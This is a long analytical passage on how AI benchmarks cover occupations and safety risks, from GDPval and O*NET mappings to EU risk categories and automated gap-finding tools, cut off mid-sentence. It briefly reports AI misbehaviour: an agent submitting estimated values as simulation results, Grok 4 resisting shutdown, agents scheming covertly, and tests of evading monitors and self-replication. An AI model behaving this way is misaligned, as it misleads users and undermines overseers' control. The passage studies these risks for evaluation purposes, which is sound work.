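Changing a salary in a database is one small task in one job, but AI companies and their customers want to know how much of people's work an agent can do. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is a prominent attempt to measure this. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and each task requires a finished product such as a document or spreadsheet. Experts compare the model's product with a human expert's. According to *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported that the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human expert in 47.6% of cases.

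To judge how much of people's work that figure represents, an auditor needs a list of that work, and the US government publishes one.

### O*NET, a catalogue of work

O*NET is a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor maintains. A recent version has 1,016 occupation entries and 18,796 statements of particular tasks, or about 18 per occupation. It organizes work in two ways:

- **By occupation:** There are 23 job families, which contain occupations, which contain tasks. For example, the business and financial operations family includes accountants, and one of their tasks is to prepare adjusting journal entries.
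- **By activity:** There are 41 general work activities that recur across occupations, such as getting information, working with computers, and resolving conflicts. O*NET also rates how important each activity is to each occupation.

O*NET's job families follow the classification that the government uses to count workers and wages, so an auditor can attach an employment figure to each occupation. An audit needs a list made independently of AI benchmarks, and O*NET is one. But it describes work in general terms and can miss new kinds of work.

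### What 43 agent benchmarks contain

Zora Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with O*NET in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*. The benchmarks have 72,342 tasks in total, mostly in office work, web browsing, software engineering and science. GPT-5 used each task's instructions to label it with all the job families and activities that applied. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of the labels. Some disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system could count as media work or programming.

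To save money, the team labelled only 10,288 of the tasks. They drew tasks from each large benchmark in small batches until new batches added almost nothing to that benchmark's coverage. As a result, ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop supply 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the labelled ones. That is reasonable for a study of what the field as a whole tests, because those three benchmarks consist largely of similar tasks.

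Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the "domains" in O*NET and 85.4% of the "skills", the paper's name for work activities. The labels were concentrated in computing and mathematics, mainly programming, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment by the team's estimate. Three other families had very few labels, although most of their work is digital:

| Job family | Share of benchmark labels | Share of work that is digital |
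|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |

The paper gives these shares as fractions of 19,179 examples, about two for every task that GPT-5 could place. The total therefore probably counts a task once for each family it belongs to. If so, legal work has about 58 labels across all 43 benchmarks.

According to Zora Wang and colleagues, the skew arises because benchmark makers, for convenience, favour work that they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically. Coding tasks meet both conditions, but much management work does not, because its goals are often ambiguous and its results may take a long time to judge.

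The team reports a similar skew in activities. Benchmark tasks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. (The paper elsewhere puts the two together at under 5%, but they add up to 5.5%.) The team calculated these shares by multiplying each occupation's workforce by the importance of the activity to that occupation, then dividing the total among all 41 activities. The average share is therefore 2.4%, and neither activity falls below it, so these figures are weak evidence of a skew. The benchmarks also contain very little interaction with other people, which is stronger evidence because most jobs involve it.

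### Does one item cover a whole profession?

The paper defines coverage as the share of paths through the taxonomy, from its broadest level to its most detailed, that at least one task reaches. But the published figures fit a much coarser count, which would make the overall domain figure of 56.5% less impressive than if it measured coverage of the taxonomy's hundreds of occupations. That figure equals 13 out of 23, and the overall skill figure equals 35 out of 41. Each benchmark's domain figure is also a multiple of 1/23, which would be very unlikely if the team had counted occupations. All but three of the skill figures are multiples of 1/41.

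Coverage of 56.5% therefore almost certainly means that 13 of the 23 job families have at least one task. A single contract-review task would be enough to mark the whole legal family, including judges and paralegals, as covered. By this measure, GDPval covers 11 of the 23 families, or 48%, but its 44 occupations are only about 4% of the entries in O*NET.

GDPval also accounts for most of the field's breadth. The other 42 benchmarks add only two families to its 11, and 11 activities to its 24. But GDPval covers each occupation thinly, because OpenAI released only five tasks for each. If a model matched the expert on three of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 23% to 88%. Five tasks are also unlikely to represent everything O*NET lists for an occupation.

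A benchmark with many items may still cover little of a job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports coverage of O*NET's intermediate work activities, which are more specific than the 41 general ones. The paper's benchmark has 114 items for economists, but they cover only two of the ten activities relevant to economists' work.

Benchmarks can also include only the simplest tasks from a family of work. Zora Wang and colleagues broke agents' work into steps and found that most tasks outside computing, business and office work had six steps or fewer.

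### Two later mappings

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built with more than 250 industry experts, uses a finer list. It starts from O*NET and keeps occupations whose main products can be made at a computer and checked objectively. It groups these into 51 subdomains, such as manufacturing operations and biomolecular design, and adds four for newer digital work that O*NET lacks. When it maps earlier benchmarks onto these 55 subdomains, 16 major ones together leave 13 empty.

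The table compares these results with those of Zora Wang and colleagues, converted from percentages to counts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families (of 23) | Work activities (of 41) | Subdomains (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional documents and files | 11 | 24 | 16 |
| WebArena | Using websites | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| OSWorld | Using desktop software | 7 | 19 | 5 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 5 | 7 | 14 |
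| SWE-bench | Fixing code | 3 | 7 | 5 |

GDPval is the broadest of the five benchmarks in every column, but the two studies disagree about the Remote Labor Index and WebArena, partly because they measured breadth differently. Zora Wang and colleagues labelled individual tasks and had only nine from the Remote Labor Index, a sample small enough that it can make the benchmark look narrower than it is. Sun, Han and colleagues used each benchmark's published categories, applications or occupations, which can make a benchmark look broader than its tasks are. The Remote Labor Index draws on the categories of the freelance marketplace Upwork.

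*Agents' Last Exam* itself has tasks in all 55 subdomains, which is unsurprising because it drew up the list first and then collected tasks to fill it. Its first screening kept only 117 of the 867 occupations in the official classification, whereas Zora Wang and colleagues count 743 O*NET occupations that involve some computer use. Requiring objectively checkable products makes automatic scoring possible, but it excludes some of the work that other benchmarks also avoid.

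The new benchmark also has categories with few tasks. One of its three public tiers is designed for breadth and has 55 tasks, one for each subdomain. The average over that tier may be useful, but a model's result in any one subdomain comes from a single task.

The other mapping is part of a system to help banks compare models. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 benchmarks by hand into O*NET's 41 activities, and the benchmarks covered only 24 of them. The 17 activities without benchmarks were mostly physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, staffing, coaching and negotiating. Hudson kept them in the taxonomy so that the gaps would be visible.

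Hudson's 452 benchmarks covered 24 activities, while the 43 collected by Zora Wang and colleagues covered 35, partly because the collections differ. Hudson took benchmarks from one website that gathers published model results, while Zora Wang and colleagues sought out agent benchmarks, including two for social interaction and two for physical work. They also had GPT-5 label each task separately, whereas Hudson labelled each benchmark as a whole. As a result, Zora Wang and colleagues credit GDPval with 24 activities, while Hudson credits a version of it with fewer than half as many.

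Benchmarks cover the 24 activities very unevenly. Hudson assigns 328 benchmarks to processing information and 303 to making decisions and solving problems, but only two to developing objectives and strategies and one to controlling machines. Some benchmarks also don't directly test the activity they are assigned to. The 21 listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include two on health conversations, but also MMLU and a translation test. A nurse might use knowledge that MMLU tests, but answering its questions doesn't involve caring for anyone. Four of the 21 are versions of the same test under slightly different names, so the counts also overstate how varied the benchmarks are.

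Changing the method can therefore raise the number of covered activities from 24 to 35, and neither figure reliably measures how much work benchmarks test. The studies agree more about where the gaps are. Both studies that used the 41 activities found many benchmarks for handling information and few for dealing with people.

### Should benchmarks match the labour market?

The skew matters when people treat progress across agent benchmarks as progress on work in general, and when developers concentrate on whatever the benchmarks measure. An individual benchmark need not match the labour market. SWE-bench, for example, has no reason to include legal work. Nobody averages the 43 benchmarks into one score, so the skew does not distort a particular number the way missing updates distorted the database company's.

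Employment is also only one way to weight occupations. It measures how many people do a job, but not whether anyone wants an agent to do it. Zora Wang and colleagues also weighted occupations by total pay and again found management underrepresented. *JobBench* (2026) objects to economic weights in general because they present AI as a replacement for workers. It starts instead from work that professionals want to delegate, according to the Stanford SALT Lab, whose survey data it uses. Weighting by where people already use agents would probably give programming a larger share.

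None of these alternatives gives an obvious reason for legal work to have 0.3% of the labels. They mainly make the right size of each share debatable. A benchmark maker deciding what to build next needs to know only that a large, mostly digital field has very few tasks.

#### Does skill with software transfer?

A better defence of the emphasis on programming is that agents who code well can use code for accounting, engineering or research. Zora Wang and colleagues partly agree but argue that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other fields.

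Results from *Agents' Last Exam* support that reply. Sun, Han and colleagues classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, and traced about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge of the field. Agents also tended to write scripts where a professional would use specialized software.

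In one task, this agent had to use the engineering program Moldex3D to simulate how plastic fills a mould, then report the resulting pressures, forces and times. The agent found the right settings and submitted a results file in the required format. But some of the values were estimates rather than results from a completed simulation, and it scored 0.48 out of 1. A programming benchmark might have shown that the agent could write the file, but not that it would submit estimates in place of simulation results.

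Average scores also differed widely by field. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both scored roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, about 50% to 55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. These scores are mixed evidence that ability transfers between fields. Models did fairly well in law, which agent benchmarks rarely cover, so some ability evidently carries over, but the low education scores show that doing well in one field does not guarantee doing well in another. The tasks may also be harder in some fields than in others, and the public set has only about 150 tasks across 13 broad domains.

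#### Is physical work out of scope?

Zora Wang and colleagues kept physical work in their taxonomy to give a full picture of the labour market, although it seems unfair to count roofing as a gap in a benchmark for agents that can only work through a computer. They added two benchmarks with physical tasks but found few suitable ones, and they advise caution about their results for physical fields.

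This objection is right about the coverage percentage. If all ten empty job families were mainly physical and an auditor dropped them, coverage would rise from 57% to 100% without any new tasks. But legal work would still have 0.3% of the labels and management 1.4%, and the objection does not apply to those families because most of their work is digital. Dropping whole families would also exclude the digital work that many physical jobs involve, such as scheduling and keeping records.

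### When a task is included but not fully scored

All these mappings show what benchmarks ask agents to do, but not how much of the result the scoring checks. Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark makers publish a one-page record that separates the two. Its four fields are shown here for a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
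| Represented activity | The kind of work | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools, role and starting point | A file called users.csv, login details and a simulated cloud storage service |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script, and a stored file whose rows match users.csv |
| Evaluated result | What the scoring checks | The script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

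For the first field, they sorted O*NET's task statements into 18 activities, such as analysis, inspection and record-keeping, because they found O*NET's own activities unsuitable for their purpose. An auditor finds gaps in scoring by comparing the last two fields. In the example, the stored rows must match users.csv, but no test checks whether they do.

#### The users.csv example

The task tells the agent to write a script that uploads the local file users.csv to a dated folder in the storage service. Six tests determine whether it passes. To find out what would pass, Hua and colleagues ran the tests on the benchmark's reference solution and three altered versions of it.

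| Script | Six original tests | With one added check |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads users.csv correctly | Pass | Pass |
| Uploads five made-up users | Pass | Fail |
| Uploads only the first row | Pass | Fail |
| Scrambles every email address | Pass | Fail |

The added check compares the uploaded rows with users.csv. It needed no change to the task, and it separated the correct script from all three faulty ones. Without it, a pass shows only that the agent can put a plausible file in the right place. A company that relied on such a pass to move its customer list could lose every email address.

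#### Gap or boundary?

No test can check everything an employer might want, so Hua and colleagues distinguish evaluation gaps from scope boundaries. An unchecked requirement is an evaluation gap if it comes from the task's own materials or from what the makers claim the benchmark measures. It is a scope boundary if an auditor only infers it from how such work is usually done. In that case, the score is still valid for the makers' claim but does not support a broader one.

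The missing check in the users.csv task is an evaluation gap because the task says to upload that particular file. In OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, some checks count as missing because of what the makers claim the benchmark tests, which is reasoning grounded in the documents. One question requires the model to find monthly defence spending for 1940 and 1953 and adjust for inflation. The scoring checks only the final number, so a model could get full marks by remembering the answer. Asking for the source tables and intermediate values would show that the model had reasoned from the documents.

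One GDPval task, which asks the model to create a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants, has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. In a real office, someone would have to approve and file the tool. Neither the task nor OpenAI's description of the benchmark mentions this, so Hua and colleagues treat it as a scope boundary. The instructions do require the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the public scoring guide does not check this, which leaves an evaluation gap for anyone who scores with the guide. The gap is less of a problem for the expert comparisons behind GDPval's headline results, because the experts judge the whole document.

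Under the rule, benchmark makers can easily remove some gaps by claiming less, which is legitimate if people who cite the score narrow their claims too. The rule is harder to apply when a claim is vague. For example, OpenAI presents GDPval as a test of realistic, economically valuable work, and a grant manager could reasonably argue that realistic work includes getting approval. Recording the source of each requirement does not settle that dispute, but it shows readers what it is about.

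#### How common are unchecked outputs?

Hua and colleagues examined the tests for all 25 public tasks in the part of APEX-SWE that involves connecting business and cloud services. For each task, they identified which content in the output should come from a source, such as a data file or a ticketing system, and whether the tests compared that content with the source. The tests checked all of this content in 12 tasks, some in 10, and none in 3. In 13 tasks, therefore, an agent could change some of the content it took from the source and still pass.

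The authors reached most of these verdicts by reading the test code, and confirmed two by running faulty scripts. One was for the users.csv task, and the other was for a task that requires an agent to archive customer-support tickets. The script for the ticket task never contacted the ticketing system. It uploaded a file with column headings but no tickets and reported that it had archived nothing, yet it passed all 14 tests.

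Two authors coded the tasks separately and agreed on 21 of the 25. They then clarified the definitions, and a third author agreed with the final verdict on every task. This is good evidence that the definitions are clear, but the authors refined them on the same 25 tasks, so agreement might be lower on new ones.

Most tasks with gaps in their tests produce collections of records, a pattern that benchmark makers can use. Of the 13 tasks that are not fully checked, 11 produce collections, whereas ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value, such as one copied support ticket. A test for one expected value is easy to write, but checking a collection means comparing every row with its source, and a test that checks only the format or one row can seem sufficient.

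The audit does not show that any model's APEX-SWE score is too high. An agent that copies the data faithfully passes with or without the extra checks, and Hua and colleagues did not measure how often agents submit altered data. Their sample also excludes the benchmark's debugging tasks. But the mould simulation shows that an agent may fill in values it has not properly obtained, and the tests for these 13 tasks could miss such values.

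The O*NET mappings can also count work as covered when the tests don't check it, because GPT-5 labelled tasks from their instructions without considering the tests. An auditor who used the same method on the users.csv task would count record-keeping as covered, even though an agent could scramble every email address in the records and still pass.

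## Which risks do safety benchmarks leave untested?

Safety benchmarks test whether a model behaves harmfully or could help someone cause harm. Gaps in them are more dangerous than gaps in work benchmarks, because people use a good safety result as evidence that harm will not happen. An employer who finds no legal tasks in a work benchmark can treat an agent's legal ability as unknown. A safety suite with no items on weapons also leaves the weapons risk unknown, but a high overall score can make that risk look low.

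Suppose a suite has 1,000 items on fraud, hate speech and privacy. Before seeing the results, a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model would give dangerous help to someone building a weapon. The model then passes the suite. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of passing if the risk is high ÷ chance of passing if the risk is low)

If weapons risk has no bearing on how models answer the 1,000 items, high-risk and low-risk models are equally likely to pass, and the regulator's estimate stays at 20% after a pass. A pass is indirect evidence of lower weapons risk if developers who train a model carefully on fraud usually do the same for weapons. For example, if high-risk models passed 60% of the time and low-risk models 90%, a pass would lower the estimate to about 14%.

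One study gives some reason to doubt that link. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk. Agreement among the four rankings of the models was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical. Twelve models is a small sample, and the benchmarks differ in method, so the result does not rule out a modest link.

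Passing a category with few test items is also weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model passes all n items on a risk, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. This limit is 1% for 300 items but 26% for ten (by the exact formula). With no items, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Readers often cannot tell which risks a benchmark suite omits. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% document which risks they leave out. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), 21 people explored a website that grades models on safety. Twenty said they understood what the scores represent, but only ten said they understood what the scores do not represent.

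### Uneven topics in early refusal tests

Many safety benchmarks check whether a model refuses harmful requests. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to sort the items in ten such datasets into 44 categories. The datasets had many items on fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, but only about a third as many on self-harm as on fraud. A model could therefore handle self-harm badly without much effect on its overall score.

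Xie and colleagues built the 44 categories by merging the category lists of earlier datasets and splitting up broad labels such as "illegal activities". Four of them then reviewed every item that fit none of the categories, and revised the list until they all agreed it needed no more changes. This method can find a topic that one dataset omits and another includes, but not one that all ten datasets omit.

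Xie and colleagues' benchmark has 440 items, ten in each category, including new ones for categories that earlier datasets had neglected. When they tested more than 50 models, nearly all refused most requests involving harassment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. Whether a model should refuse legal questions is debatable, so the benchmark lets users ignore categories they consider acceptable.

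A benchmark with the same number of items in each category is useful for comparing categories, but it doesn't match the mix of requests that models receive. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, took most of its category-balanced set from SORRY-Bench, but the harmful requests it drew from real conversations were heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. A benchmark that copied this mix would have few items on weapons.

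Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often such requests occur. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. Self-harm made up 0.05% of requests in a collection of real conversations, and sexual content 5.93%. By their formula, about 0.001% of all requests would be self-harm requests that the model answered, compared with 0.9% for sexual content. (The paper prints 0.12% for sexual content, which does not follow from its own figures.)

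As with database updates, the weights should also reflect how much harm a failure can do, so test items about weapons need to be a far larger share of a safety suite than weapons requests are of all requests.

### What the usual benchmarks miss on the EU's list

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Code names capabilities that could make a model dangerous, such as offensive hacking, and propensities, such as a tendency to discriminate. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 13 of these capabilities and nine propensities with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks.

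Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that commercial developers often report: MMLU, BBQ (a test of social bias), CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Experts labelled 597 sampled questions with every capability and propensity each one tested. The team then compared three language models with the experts and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

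The shares below are averages that weight each benchmark equally. They add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

| Category | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Tendency to deploy harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Handling images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
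| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| AI research and development | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The large categories are less well tested than they look. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU questions, labeled this way because a wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination. The audit's 115,700 MMLU questions also include practice and training questions, while the MMLU test itself has only 14,042. A single benchmark, BBQ, supplied 96% of the bias questions.

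Some of Gemini's labels are doubtful. Nearly every question labelled "tendency to deploy harmfully" came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Gemini gave that label to 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions and gave the hallucination label to exactly the same number. The matching counts suggest that it applied a standard group of labels to most of the benchmark.

The five empty categories are more believable because Gemini, if anything, applied labels too freely, and because a standalone exam question could hardly show whether an agent would hide its actions from a supervisor. The agreement figures add little support, since the expert sample probably contained no examples of these categories either.

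#### Which of the EU's four risks has the worst gap?

The Code requires developers who follow it to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Prandi and colleagues assigned the capabilities and propensities to these risks and calculated that 88.2% of the questions were relevant to manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control.

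The figure for manipulation is high because it includes questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The figure for loss of control also overstates coverage. Of its 844 questions, 813 came from the category for misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reached nearly the opposite view of two of these risks. It describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and manipulation testing as in its early stages. Vanschoren looked at specialised safety tests, while Prandi and colleagues looked at benchmarks that developers commonly report. Both can be right, because a good hacking test gives no evidence about a model until someone runs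 it on that model.

### Have the gaps been filled?

Specialised tests now cover at least part of four of the five empty categories. The table draws on Li and colleagues' catalogue of 40 agent-safety benchmarks and on *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks.

| Empty category in the 2025 audit | Test | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | SHADE-Arena | Whether agents can pursue a hidden harmful goal while a monitor watches |
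| Self-replication or self-improvement | RepliBench | 86 tasks that an agent might need to do to copy itself |
| AI research and development | PostTrainBench | Whether agents can carry out the later stages of training a model |
| Colluding with other AI systems | ColludeBench | Secret coordination in markets, auctions and reviews |
| Poor coordination with other AI systems | No dedicated test among the 40 | |

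Some of these tests appeared in 2025, the same year as the audit. The audit's empty categories meant that the benchmarks developers usually reported could not reveal these risks, even if other tests could.

Li and colleagues compared the 40 benchmarks with ten risk categories. Nine benchmarks focus on risks from several agents working together, seven on corrupted memory and six on loss of human control. None focuses on robustness, though seven test it incidentally. Robustness includes whether an agent behaves consistently in equivalent situations and whether an early mistake grows as the agent works.

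A category with several benchmarks can still have a serious gap. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software may shorten it and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents of this, but none of the seven memory benchmarks tests for it. Most benchmarks are also artificial, and only five of the 40 use real tools in a contained system or live websites.

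One author assigned the categories, so the counts involve judgment. Language models then suggested no change to 99.1% of the assignments, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the reliability of the assignments because the models saw the existing answers.

Language is another gap, since Solanke found that 165 of the 195 safety benchmarks are in English only. The best-known benchmarks also mostly test familiar risks, while newer and more specialised ones cover several risks that matter in deployment.

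Emmerson and colleagues built a website, the Systemic Risk Index, that groups 19 public benchmarks under the EU's four risks, with 1,188 items and results for 18 models. Each risk has some public tests, though the researchers say that coverage is uneven. They also reworded the items and placed them in realistic settings. When they counted only the worst response to each item, the models' scores fell by about 15 to 37 points. A safe answer to one version of a request therefore does not guarantee a safe answer to another, although some drop is inevitable when taking the lowest of several scores.

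### Can other kinds of testing cover an empty category?

Developers may still have examined a risk that benchmarks leave out, because they also use red-teaming, in which experts look for harmful behaviour. The AI Act requires such adversarial testing as well as standardised evaluation, according to the text of Article 55 in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and comparatively broad risk assessment.

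Testing by human experts and simulations are better than fixed questions for some risks. Vanschoren argues that a fixed benchmark may miss unforeseen behaviour and that expert adversaries may get around it, whereas human experts can follow up on what they find. Simulations can also test actions that a written answer cannot reveal. Li and colleagues describe a study that tested whether models resist being shut down, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Grok 4 resisted in 97% of its trials.

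However, a reassuring result from a simulation may not apply elsewhere. In another study in the catalogue, removing one tool cut the rate of scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, from 59% to 3%. Someone who had tested only the setup without the tool would have concluded that the risk was low.

Auditors can also search a trained model for hidden behaviour, but the value of a clean result depends on how often they detect such behaviour when it exists. If the regulator with a 20% estimate uses an audit that detects 60% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 9%. Solanke cites AuditBench, which measures how well AI investigators uncover hidden behaviour. Their success depends on the tools they use and on how the model was trained, so the detection rate would be hard to establish for a new model.

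Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models, often confidentially, but say this work isn't part of a standard public record. The lack of a public record is a fair reason to question a developer's public safety claim, but it doesn't prove that the developer skipped the test. An outsider should mark the risk as unknown, while a regulator who can read the confidential report may be able to say more.

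Other forms of testing can have coverage gaps too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that nine monitor only two to four areas of risk. Most developers do not explain why they prioritised some risks and left out others. As with benchmarks, an auditor can compare red-team reports with a taxonomy, recording which risks the experts examined, how long they spent and what access they had.

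### Whose list of risks?

The list of risks an audit uses can determine which gaps it finds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Code's four risks as a mandatory minimum, because developers must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose. An audit that checks only the four would miss this second duty.

The four risks were a compromise of sorts. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a dispute during the negotiations over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. The final list covers fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation.

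In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They checked these for seven categories taken from earlier research: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. Developers reported little, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers can give authoritative figures for some costs and working conditions.

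Bias looks well covered in one audit and poorly covered in the other because the audits measure different things. Prandi and colleagues found more than 56,000 questions about bias in the available tests, while Reuel and colleagues looked at the results developers publish and found that developers were reporting less about it.

Each list also omits much of what the other covers. The EU's four risks do not include a data centre's carbon emissions. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint reports by developers and outside safety testers because those reports dealt with subjects such as biosecurity, which their seven categories do not cover. An auditor needs both lists to support a claim that a model is "safe", but only the relevant part of one to support a claim about weapons risk.

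The MIT AI Risk Repository combines many lists of risks, which reduces the chance of missing a known one. Its *Repository Update* (2025) counts more than 1,600 risks from 65 published frameworks, sorted into 24 subdomains. When the repository launched with 23 subdomains, the average framework mentioned only 34% of them and the broadest 70%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. But *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) argues that the full repository is too large for planning an audit and does not explain how to measure any of its risks. An auditor could start with the subdomains and use the detailed entries only where a model's intended use makes them relevant.

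Even a combined list contains only risks that somebody has already described. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for predefined, known risks and 33 test for new forms of anticipated risks. Only two test for unforeseen risks.

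## Can gaps be found without a taxonomy written by people?

An audit based on a list that people wrote will miss whatever they did not think of. Instead of using such a list, a program can derive categories from the benchmark's own items or compare the items with concepts extracted from inside a language model.

### EvalTree: sorting the items

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, present a program that arranges a benchmark's items into a tree of skills. It has four steps:

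1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each item with its solution and writes a short description of the skill needed.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. A clustering method divides the items into two to ten groups with similar descriptions, then divides each group again, and so on.
4. Working up from the smallest groups, GPT-4o mini describes each group by summarizing the descriptions below it.

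The program then calculates a model's accuracy on every group and tests whether that accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. Suppose the database company sets the threshold at 75%. Model X solved 10 of the 20 joins, and a model with a true success rate of 75% would score that low only 1.4% of the time, so joins would count as a weakness. If a model does badly on algebra as a whole but well on a large part of it, the program searches further down the tree for a more specific weakness. On MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of problems that apply trigonometry to geometry.

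To test EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues invented results for a hypothetical model that did badly on ten chosen skills. EvalTree generally identified those skills more accurately than two earlier methods, which cost about 8 and 20 times as much to run. The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B on new problems aimed at its weaknesses. The model's accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when they used the same amount of general mathematics data.

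The tree shows which groups have few items, but it is a poor guide to how well a model does on them. By default, the program never reports a group with fewer than five items as a weakness. With a 50% threshold, it reports a group of exactly five only if the model fails all five. It also doesn't correct for testing many groups, so some of the weaknesses it reports may be due to chance.

Sorting items can also expose faulty scoring. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues found a group of requests on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

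### ErrorMap: sorting the failures

A model can fail an item for reasons that have little to do with the skill the item is meant to test. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts wrong answers instead of items. A language model compares each wrong answer with the reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It identifies the first major error and gives it a short label, then groups the labels into categories. For example, when a question asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient but none of the inactive ones, and the error was labeled "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

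Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied the method to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, which produced 17 categories. The most common, at 15.6% of errors, was leaving out something the task required. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of errors were not mainly failures of reasoning. These errors could be an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance, though half of them were mistakes in computation, which arguably belong in a test of mathematics.

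When a second model had to choose between the category assigned to an error and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is an easy test, since a random alternative will often be plainly wrong. The paper also reports "coverage" of 95.2%, which is the share of collected failures that fit a category and doesn't measure which tasks are missing from the 35 datasets.

### Why these methods cannot find an empty category

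Categories drawn from a benchmark's own items always contain at least one item, so they cannot reveal a topic the benchmark omits entirely. EvalTree's prompt enforces this limit by requiring each summary to cover the descriptions below it "without going beyond them", and ErrorMap's prompt does so by forbidding categories "that are not in the data".

A language model might well list updates if asked what the database company's benchmark lacks. But that answer would come from the model's general knowledge rather than from the benchmark.

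EvalTree could also help find empty categories if an auditor built the tree from real user requests instead of the benchmark, sorted the benchmark's items into it and looked for branches with none. Zeng and colleagues did a similar sorting when they placed college mathematics problems in a tree built from MATH. However, the program assigns each item to the nearest group even if it belongs in none of them, so some branches that should be empty would appear to have items.

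### A list of concepts from inside a model

As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every number is zero. If x is the original list and f is the longer one, then

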